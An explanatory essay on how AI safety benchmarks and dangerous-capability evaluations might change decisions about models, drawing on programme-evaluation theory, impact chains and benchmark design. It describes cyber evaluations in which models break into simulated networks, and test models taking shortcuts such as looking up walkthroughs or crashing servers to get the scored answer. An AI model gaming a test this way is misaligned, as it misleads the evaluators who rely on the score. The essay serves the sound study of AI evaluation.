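# Tracing the impact of AI safety benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations

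## Simple, complicated and complex work, and where benchmark building might fall

AI safety benchmarks are standard tests of the harm an AI model might do or help someone do. The people who build and fund them want to know whether a good test will change what a company or government does with a model. Builders usually justify the work by describing a chain of events in which researchers publish a test, AI companies and governments run it, the results enter an official document, and someone makes a different decision about a model because of them. How far anyone can plan this chain in advance, or trace it afterwards, depends on the kind of work involved. People who evaluate health and social programmes have argued over a similar problem for more than twenty years, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

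### The tests, and where the results go

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A safety benchmark measures harmful behaviour, resistance to misuse, or a capability that could cause serious harm. An item might be a message requesting instructions for making a nerve agent at home. The model passes if it refuses, and its score is the share of such messages it refuses. Most safety benchmarks score in roughly this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 relied mainly or solely on a binary outcome such as harmful or harmless.

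Safety scores need more interpretation than scores in a field like mathematics. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, yet someone concerned with safety may judge it the worse model because, unlike GPT-2, it can produce a weapon design. Somebody has to decide how much of a capability is too much, and the team that built the test seldom makes that decision.

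A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biology, regardless of whether it tends to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs evaluations in which a model must break into a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these networks so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary user could get them to do the same.

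Some tests belong to both categories. DualChem, which the company Scale AI published in October 2026, is a benchmark in form. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), its purpose is to help government agencies judge the risk that a model poses in chemistry.

Results from either kind of test can matter in model cards, safety frameworks and government testing. A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and limits; developers often call the long form a system card. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability at which that policy, or a government procedure, calls for action. In the United States, government testing falls to a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was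 called the US AI Safety Institute when it obtained access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, under the agreements in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It had been renamed CAISI by the time it announced tests of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

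An outside team that builds a test controls none of these places. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the British and American governments also run tests, but a builder does depend on other people's decisions once the test is published.

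### A recipe, a rocket and a child

The distinction evaluators use for such situations comes from Canadian health policy. *Complicated and Complex Systems* (Glouberman and Zimmerman, 2002), a discussion paper for the national commission on the future of health care, sorts problems into simple, complicated and complex, and gives one everyday example of each.

| | Simple: following a recipe | Complicated: sending a rocket to the moon | Complex: raising a child |
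|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a formula | Essential | Necessary, often not sufficient | Limited |
| Expertise | Helpful, not required | Essential, at a high level and in several fields | Helpful, neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Repeatability | Cooks can repeat it easily | One success makes the next more likely | One success gives experience but no assurance |
| Outcome | Good every time with the best recipes | Highly certain | Uncertain |

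The last two columns differ in how much can be learned from one case for the next, not in size or difficulty. A moon launch is harder than most things parents do, but rockets are alike in the ways that matter, so engineers learn from one what they need for the next. Parents can rely less on what they learned from raising one child, because every child is different.

Glouberman and Zimmerman thought that reformers had treated health care as a complicated problem, like sending a rocket to the moon, when it was a complex one, like raising a child. Their evidence was partly that experts in different countries had recommended opposite solutions to the same problem. Most Canadian provinces were merging independent hospitals into regional systems to improve efficiency, while the United Kingdom was breaking up a regional system for the same reason. If the problem were merely technical, the right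 structure ought to work anywhere. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since they also attribute many of these choices to ideology, and ideologues can disagree about a tractable problem.

They also criticize a planning method used in Ontario. The province's restructuring commission worked through nine steps, from determining net expenses to establishing the cost of the reconfigured system. Planners finished each step before they began the next, and the method left almost no room for later steps to change earlier ones. The usual account of how a benchmark leads to a safer decision is similarly linear. It may still be right, but somebody should check its assumption that there is no feedback.

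### Rogers's version for evaluators

*Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions* (Rogers, 2008) turned the distinction into a practical tool for evaluators. A programme theory is a causal model that links a programme's activities to its intended outcomes, and evaluators use it to decide what to examine. Rogers's main change was to apply the labels to aspects of a programme rather than to whole programmes, because the same programme may have simple, complicated and complex parts.

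Complicated aspects come from having many components. Several agencies may share the work, as in the campaign against river blindness in Africa, which has involved eleven governments, four international sponsors and many companies and charities since 1974. Coordinating them was laborious, but scientists knew which worm caused the disease and how to interrupt its life cycle, and everyone could work from one plan. A programme may also need several causal strands to succeed together. Worms that survived in one district would reinfest the others, so the campaign had to succeed everywhere. A benchmark team is in a comparable position if its test must both run reliably on a company's systems and measure something the company's policy mentions, since neither is enough alone.

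Causal strands can also be alternatives, with different ones working in different settings. Rogers's example is closed-circuit television in car parks. In one place, cameras cut theft because more drivers use the car park and watch over it. In another, they cut theft because the police catch the few thieves in the area. Safety tests also have alternative routes to impact. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI's result on the simulated network. An evaluator who looked only for changes to the model would miss that. AISI had consulted the centre when it built its harder networks, so a planner could have drawn this second route from the start.

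The complex aspects include recursive causality, in which an early result alters the conditions for later ones. If one leading company reports a benchmark, its rivals may feel obliged to report it too, which makes the benchmark still harder to ignore. Effects can also be disproportionate, so that a small extra push makes a large difference at a critical level but hardly any earlier. And some outcomes are emergent, meaning that the people involved decide what they are trying to achieve, and how, while the work is under way. Rogers notes that evaluators may then be unable to choose their measures in advance, which makes it difficult to compare conditions before and after.

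Rogers's *Evaluating complicated and complex programs using theory of change* describes an Australian national strategy for families and communities that had both complicated and complex aspects. The strategy ran from 2000 to 2004 through more than 600 local projects, with grants from under A$1,000 to over A$1 million. To deal with the number of projects, the evaluators drew up seven levels of outcome before the projects began, from participation and trust up to stronger communities, that any project could use. They later added a second model to deal with feedback, which showed how one achievement built the capacity for another.

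### An objection to the rocket

Not all evaluators accept the scheme. Mowles (2014), in *Complex, but not quite complex enough*, argues that a moon launch is complex, full of improvisation, disagreement and accident, and cites Apollo 13 and, from outside the moon programme, the Challenger shuttle disaster. Mowles considers all human interaction complex and thinks the scheme is popular because it lets evaluators admit complexity only when it suits them.

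The complaint about convenience is fair, and the best protection is to state beforehand what evidence would count for each label. The complaint about rockets is less serious. Engineers improvised throughout the Apollo programme and still got better at reaching the moon, and that improvement is mainly what someone deciding whether to fund a second launch needs to know about.

*From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* (Moore, Evans and colleagues, 2018) treats work as complex when the people it is supposed to influence adapt to it. A rocket does not react to the intentions of the people acting on it, whereas parents and children continually adjust to one another. On this view, a long list of components and participants makes a job complicated at most. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, official British guidance by Bicket, Christie and colleagues,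 is looser and states that complexity usually rises with the number of actions, layers and organisations involved. The test of adaptation is more useful here, because by the looser standard almost any benchmark with several users would be complex, and planners would learn very little from the label.

### The claim, and three ways to check it

This section examines the claim that benchmark building is complicated work. On this view, it needs scarce expertise and cooperation among many parties, but a competent team can plan the path from test to decision, repeat it, and trace it afterwards.

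Some evidence favours the claim. *BetterBench* (2024), which assessed 24 benchmarks, divides a benchmark's life into five stages, which would make little sense if every project were unique. Governments have also started to write procedures, although NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system, is newer still: NIST invited comments on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in late November. The lack of a settled formula need not count against the claim, because rocketry also lacked one in its early years.

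It matters more which part of the work these procedures cover. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out both building evaluations and interpreting results, and refers readers elsewhere for tests of AI agents. Written methods are growing fastest for running tests. There is much less material on what happens to a result afterwards, and the claim needs the most support there. Three checks, applied to each step separately, can provide some of that support.

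Comparing the adoption of similar tests can help show whether benchmark building is complicated or complex. If it is complicated, a team that copies the design and outreach of a successful benchmark should usually see similar adoption. If one of two sound tests of the same capability appears in every model card and the other in none, quality cannot explain the difference. An identifiable cause, such as a missing software format, would still be something a team could plan for next time. Luck, timing or one enthusiastic employee would suggest that the work is complex. The comparison has to include tests that nobody adopted, which are much harder to find than the famous ones.

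One check is whether outsiders can observe each step. Rogers cites the view that management by results suits bodies like a postal service, where anyone can see both what the staff do and what comes of it. A hidden step may still be orderly, so this check matters more for tracing than for planning. A company can run a test, report it, or tie it to a decision, and outsiders see only the reporting unless the company shows them more. Governments vary in how much they disclose. AISI published its network results with a full paper. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's draft on uplift appeared two weeks later, so publication had not stopped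 entirely, but guidance on method does not show what the centre found in any particular model or who acted on it.

Landing a rocket on the moon does not move the moon, but people react to measures, and their reactions can change the thing measured. Bicket and colleagues recount that when the British health service set targets for waiting times, some places changed their screening and reporting to meet the targets without much shortening the wait. Retailers responded similarly to a ban on multi-buy discounts for alcohol by cutting the price of single items to match the old offer, an example that *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) uses to define adaptation. The equivalent for a benchmark is Goodharting, in which developers or training processes optimise for the score and the score stops reflecting what it was meant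 to measure.

Feedback is easy to confuse with ordinary saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest network to hold "for a lot longer", and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes repeated saturation. Models that improve for unrelated reasons will outgrow a test even if no developer has ever looked at it, and a team can plan for that. To count as feedback under this check, the change must have been caused by the test's own adoption, and showing that takes evidence about what developers did after they adopted it.

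Even when the checks find feedback, a plain line of steps is the better first draft, with loops added only at the steps where it was found. *A contingency-oriented discussion of complexity in programme theories* describes how evaluators of a research programme on adolescents tried and failed to develop a more complex theory of it.

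## Drawing the chain from a test to a decision

An impact chain, the path from a published test to a safer decision, is easiest to write backward, starting with the decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises builders to find out first which decision the results will inform and who will make it. The next questions are how someone could use the model to cause harm, which capability would make the critical difference, and at what level that capability becomes dangerous.

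In their worked example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers only the next year and one jurisdiction, so attacks on nuclear plants can be ignored if the jurisdiction has none. The worry is about insiders, who already know their employer's systems, so skill at scouting a target from outside matters little. Evaluators therefore need to test only whether the AI system can write malicious code that spreads between machines inside a network without alerting standard security software. A team that had started from "cyberattacks" in general would probably have built a larger test that was less useful for this decision.

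### The steps

Once the decision is fixed, the builder can fill in the steps that lead to it. Each step needs an actor, an assumption that has to hold, and evidence that outsiders could find afterwards.

| Step | Who acts | Assumption | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The builders | Other people can obtain the test and make it work | Paper, code and tasks |
| Running | A developer or a government institute | The test answers a question they already have | A test report that names it |
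| Reporting | Whoever ran the test | They are willing and free to disclose the result | A score in a system card or government report |
| Link to a threshold | The authors of a safety framework or government procedure | The score is good evidence of the capability that the threshold describes | A document that names the test and the result that calls for action |
| Changed decision | Executives or regulators with power over release | They would have chosen differently without the result | An announcement of safeguards, delay or restricted access that cites the result |
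| Less harm | Would-be attackers, users and defenders | The decision closes off a harm that would otherwise have happened | Incident records for common harms, usually nothing for rare ones |

Some runs leave a public record. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a 2025 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that the British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release with Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. It adds that evaluators have used other tasks privately, so the lack of a public record does not prove that nobody ran a test.

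The link to a threshold is harder to establish because thresholds tend to be abstract. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which gives this example, also explains that because developers cannot run evaluations constantly, they look for a result that signals that a model is still some distance below the threshold, measured in months or in the computing power and efficiency of training. A builder should know whether a score is meant to mark the threshold or this earlier warning point. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle such questions during design, since a dispute does more damage after the results are known.

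Even a well-designed score may support some decisions better than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Righetti, a researcher on AI evaluations, that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails the relevant dangerous-capability test, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with ordinary benchmarks when they interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States for *More than Marketing?*. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. Interviewees working on products and policy often thought benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

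A company can respond to a worrying result by changing a model's design or training, adding safeguards, delaying deployment or restricting access, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts. The report also found that worrying results rarely slowed development or release much. One interviewee said that many companies ran evaluations without first deciding which results would be acceptable, and left that to executives' judgement.

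Evidence about capability did later change a decision at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections against misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who had helped to devise such policies with the nonprofit METR, adds that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The bar for acting was therefore much lower than proof of danger. A builder who hopes for this outcome should say so in the chain, because it requires a test that can convincingly rule out danger.

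Few people who build these tests will observe the final step, the harm prevented. Road safety agencies can count crashes, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an American estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. There is no comparable count of biological attacks that were never attempted.

### Company, government and independent evaluator

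The company route is the shortest because one organisation runs the test, reports it, sets the threshold and makes the decision. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees asked how anyone outside a company could verify that a model had met the conditions in the company's own policy.

On the government route, an institute runs the test and passes the results to policymakers, security agencies or the developer. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's routes to impact as informing policymakers, turning findings into international standards and protocols, and serving developers as an independent technical partner. All three depend on someone else acting. techUK (2024) reported in the institute's early months that it did not intend its evaluations to certify models as safe or unsafe.

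An independent evaluator has even less formal power. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and publishes its evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. That year it also announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

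Governments and independent evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Coefficient Giving expects tighter security to make access harder for outside evaluators. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. Its funders include the AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. Companies also need governments for some tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

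A company could still complete its route alone, though sceptics would have less reason to believe the result. The other two routes usually end with a decision by a company or a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more auditors, quality standards that prevent superficial audits, and clearer and stronger incentives for companies to accept independent audits. A planner should therefore draw the developer's consent as a condition of both outside routes, unless a law removes the need for it.

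### A published theory of change, and the indirect routes

Apollo Research tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, especially deception. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes a direct route that resembles the later steps above, in which evaluators identify a dangerous system and so make a developer less likely to deploy it. It includes two further steps as assumptions, that regulations will require independent audits and that they will require action after worrying results. Apollo sees little point in audits that lead to no intervention.

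The main difference is that Apollo's account begins with an evaluator who already has access to a model, whereas the builder of a public benchmark must first persuade somebody to run it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter theory of change, in which evaluations inform risk assessments and become part of important governance processes. Neither account covers who would adopt a particular test, or why, so the builder has to work that out.

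Apollo also claims that evaluations can have effects that do not depend on a decision about any one model. It argues that good evaluations would let researchers try an alignment method, see whether it worked, and try again before release. Many benchmark builders hope for something similar when they give researchers a target to improve on. Hardy and colleagues found that the existence of a benchmark can be enough to make a research subfield grow. They describe how an American defence agency's speech-recognition tests in the 1980s let researchers measure progress more often and pursue it faster.

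This helps safety if the test measures resistance to misuse, but it may not if the test measures hacking ability. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by a contributor to METR's tasks, argues that measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete helps cause the predicted growth in that length, even if no developer trains on the test. Open Philanthropy considered a similar objection before it invited proposals for agent benchmarks in November 2023, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. It eventually made $25 million in grants through that round.

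The round was meant to give policymakers shared evidence. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who worried about AI and experts who did not had made the same predictions about scores on existing benchmarks, so those scores could hardly settle their disagreement. Open Philanthropy hoped that harder and more realistic tasks would bring the two sides closer, and that policymakers could then set requirements in proportion to the risk. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also describes the institute's published findings as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. Experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the early case for such policies overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about risk. In a later call, Coefficient Giving asks for tests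 that can establish a serious risk as well as rule one out.

Accountability is the other indirect route that people often claim. Apollo expects companies to take more care if they know an audit is coming, but warns that a company could also use audits as a fig leaf. Anthropic's account of its own experience gives some support to Apollo's expectation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that after the company published a report on its stricter protections, staff considering changes to them often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. A benchmark could have this effect without changing any single release, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

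### An illustrative calculation

The chance that a test changes a decision shrinks quickly when several uncertain steps must happen first. Suppose a team has published a test, and each step has the following invented probability, given that the previous steps have happened: 0.5 that a company runs the test, 0.5 that it reports the result, 0.4 that it ties the result to a threshold, and 0.2 that a decision changes. The chance that all four happen is 0.02, or 2%.

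0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02

The team has a one-in-fifty chance of changing a decision through the company route. That chance would only double if the company were certain to run the test, but it would increase fivefold if a result tied to a threshold were certain to change a decision. The estimate leaves out companies that act on results they never report, so the true chance would be somewhat higher.

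Suppose a second route, through government, has a 0.03 chance of success. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.049.

A second route adds less when it depends on the same condition as the first. Suppose neither route can work unless the developer's leaders take the risk seriously, which has a chance of 0.1. If they do, the company route has a 0.2 chance of succeeding and the government route has a 0.3 chance. Each route alone still has its old chance of 0.02 or 0.03, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.044. It is lower because the two routes tend to succeed in the same cases, and a second success adds nothing if the first has already changed the decision. In the extreme case, where the company route succeeds only when the government route does,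 that chance is 0.03. Apollo likewise recommends combining risk-reduction methods that are as uncorrelated as possible.

A test with such a small chance of changing a decision can still be worth its cost. Open Philanthropy expected the grants in its 2023 round to range from $0.3 million to $3 million. A test that costs $1 million and has a 0.02 chance of changing a decision breaks even when the change is worth $50 million. A change that cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $100 million. Large enough stakes would justify almost any project by this reasoning, so a funder should also compare the test with other uses of the money and subtract any harm the test might do.

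### What a straight line leaves out

Rogers warns that simple causal models omit other influences on an outcome and so tend to overstate what a programme contributed. A benchmark could likewise be credited with decisions that would have been the same without it. Many of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees cited OpenAI's delay of GPT-4 as an action that followed from evaluation. But OpenAI delayed the release to test the model and add safeguards, so at least part of the decision came before the results. In the invented example, suppose the 0.2 includes every case in which a company strengthens its safeguards after a worrying score. If the company would have done so anyway in three-quarters of those cases, the chance that the test makes the difference falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

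A straight line also omits feedback from a test's use to its validity. Some of this feedback is helpful. Weidinger and colleagues imagine developers learning after release that users often misunderstand and misapply working code, and then adding a test of the code's readability.

Feedback can also make a result less reliable. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though it also says the company's calls did not seem unreasonable. Tying a test to a more disruptive decision strengthens one link in the chain but also gives the people who interpret the test a reason to prefer one answer.

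Rogers still accepts simple models when people need only a general orientation and know the model is a simplification. A benchmark team is usually in that position before it starts building. If nobody can name the person who would link a score to a threshold, the team can still talk to possible users and change the design without much work. It should also keep a dated copy of the chain, including its guess at what each decision-maker would do without the test, so that anyone who later tries to trace the effect can see what the team expected before the results were known.

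## Building a test that others can run and trust

Once a team knows whose decision it hopes to inform, it has to design tasks and a scoring method to test for the harm. This part of the impact chain looks most like engineering, because other teams have faced the same choices and written down what they did. But the test has to be convenient enough for outsiders to run, and its score has to mean what they think it means, and a choice that helps with one of these aims can hurt the other.

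### From a harm to a set of tasks

A test can rarely reproduce the harm itself, so builders measure an ability that stands in for it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides a software attack into four levels: finding a flaw, triggering it, using it to run unauthorised code, and achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. In the benchmark CyberGym, a model only has to trigger a flaw that the task describes. In ExploitGym, the model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to use it to run unauthorised code. A score of 20% would mean something quite different on each. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, say what they leave out, and measure component abilities separately. Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025),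 a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that this work needs specialists, such as biologists for tests of biological risk.

Where a benchmark's tasks come from affects how realistic they are and how much work they take to prepare. Cybench uses 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. CVE-Bench recreates 40 critical flaws in real web applications, each of which took 5 to 24 hours to rebuild. CyberGym draws its 1,507 tasks from a Google service that searches for bugs automatically, which limits it to the kinds of memory error that such tools detect reliably. Model-written tasks take even less work, but Vanschoren warns that they can be unreliable.

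Tasks should be hard enough to leave room for better models, but not so hard that every current model scores zero. When Cybench came out, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, and no model solved one that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The longest had taken about 25 hours, which left plenty of room for better models. Partial credit helps distinguish models that would otherwise score zero. In ExploitBench, which has five milestones, no publicly deployed model gained full control of the target, but four reached the middle milestone. Builders can also make the same tasks harder, for example by switching on standard software defences. Claude Mythos solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks with these defences off, and 45 with them on.

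With a human baseline, users can judge whether a score of 10% is good or bad. Cybench's builders got solve times at almost no cost because the competitions had already recorded them. But these are the fastest team's times, so users can infer little from them about an ordinary professional and less about a novice. NAAIMES wants baselines to be statistically robust, which usually means paying people to attempt the tasks.

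### Scoring, secrecy, software and cost

Automatic scoring costs the least. In a hacking challenge, the model has to find a hidden string, and a program checks its answer. But the model may get the string without using the skill being tested. NIST found models looking up walkthroughs online and crashing servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. ExploitGym used two AI models to read the transcripts and detect such shortcuts.

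Free-text answers need a judge, and many builders use another language model. NAAIMES says that they should compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Yu and colleagues did this for a small demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health. Their model judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, and most disagreements arose when the expert read more into a response than it explicitly stated. Experts are slow and expensive, but NAAIMES warns that automation draws builders towards measuring whatever a machine can score.

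Public items are easy to run and inspect, but they can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) describes a test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later. GPT-4 had probably memorised the earlier problems. A builder can keep some items private, as the AILuminate safety benchmark does, or let a trusted body hold them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that withholds its test data from models until the evaluation. However, users cannot examine private items, and NAAIMES recommends that they examine a benchmark's items before choosing it.

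Builders may hold items back to avoid helping attackers, as well as to prevent contamination. A test of refusals contains requests, which are of little use to an attacker, but a capability test may contain a working exploit or laboratory protocol as its answer key. Benchmarks built from flaws that are already public, like CVE-Bench, add less risk. In biology, a correct answer might be what an attacker lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a laboratory trial whose advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. A builder could publish the questions and withhold the answers, but outsiders would then have to send their results to the builder for scoring.

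Shared software removes one practical obstacle to running a test. The best-known example is Inspect, a toolkit AISI released in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set up repeatable, multi-step tests, score them, compare models and keep detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, METR built its evaluation platform on top of it, and other governments use it too. A builder who writes a test for Inspect can therefore reach several likely users. Those users will still need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage calls to model providers, and computing power. AISI notes that most teams build all this from scratch. Many builders don't provide even the basics. Eriksson and colleagues cite *BetterBench*'s finding that only four of its 24 benchmarks came with scripts for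 replicating their results.

The cost of running a test affects the scores as well as the number of users. Testing 11 models on CyberGym took more than $40,000 in model access and 1,000 hours on high-end chips. To save money, CyberGym mostly left extended reasoning off. Turning it on for GPT-5 raised the success rate from 7.7% to 22.0%, so the cheaper setting had shown only about a third of what the model could do.

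Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it uses up test items too. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on items that don't count toward the final score, or they will overfit. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 40-task benchmark, that would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score. A builder who expects serious elicitation should plan for a larger set and publish the split.

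### Does the score measure what it claims to?

A test has construct validity if its score measures what it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues recount a clear failure, in which an image model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

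Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because their scores are several steps removed from the harm. Builders reduce an idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts, then to a model's answers, then to a score. Yu and colleagues examined 210 benchmarks for weaknesses in this process. They searched major conferences and a preprint library by keyword, kept English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark, and coded each one for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects the score to the real world. A second author checked each set of codes. New patterns stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, but the team continued to 210 to be sure.

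| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Cover only known risks with predefined triggers | 170 (81%) |
| Use fixed data | 186 (89%) |
| Test a single exchange, with no further conversation | 143 (68%) |
| Ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
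| Justify those levels on principle | 14 (7%) |

Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative. Their sampling method is better suited to finding types of weakness than to estimating how common each one is across the field. Not every feature in the table is a defect. Fixed data make it easier to compare models, and a single exchange may be enough to test whether a model will provide a dangerous recipe.

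The review proposes ten remedies. To widen coverage, builders should state what they omit, search for unfamiliar failures, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. To make scores more informative about risk, they should account for how common each kind of request is, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. To improve measurement, they should define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of everything, base prompts on real use, and revise the test with help from affected communities. A 37-item checklist marks the effort each step requires. Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and found that the benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15.

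A short calculation shows why the frequency of requests matters. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of AIR 2024's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. In a large collection of real conversations, however, 5.93% of requests were for sexual content and only 0.79% involved violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that the model does not refuse by how often such requests occur:

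sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115

violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012

The estimated exposure is almost ten times higher for sexual content. These figures come from the paper's appendix, because a table in the main text swaps the two refusal rates. The method suits common harms but would be misleading for bioweapons, where requests are rare and one success could matter more than everything else in the table combined.

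Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre reached similar conclusions with a different method. They started from one well-known critique of benchmarks, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. They grouped the complaints under nine headings, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. The review shows that complaints about validity recur across many fields, but it cannot show how many benchmarks are sound, because the papers were selected for being critical. One such complaint is that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one.

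### Five scorers for the same answers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much a score depends on the benchmark builder's choices. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model, its instructions and the scoring scale). They then ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers could not come from differences in the answers.

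For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer affected the share of answers counted as unsafe more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of that share was 15.5 percentage points across scorers with the prompts held fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets with the scorer held fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

Some scorers gave very different results. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked about 97% of answers to its own prompts as unsafe, because it counted almost anything that resembled an answer. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of answers to the same prompts as unsafe. A company that had promised to keep unsafe answers below 20% would pass or fail depending on the scorer.

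Rankings were more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models throughout, and two models with their refusals removed stayed among the four least safe. The seven models in the middle moved much more, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine rank positions. A benchmark may therefore reliably identify a very unsafe model without reliably showing which of two ordinary models is safer, the comparison a buyer or regulator is more likely to face.

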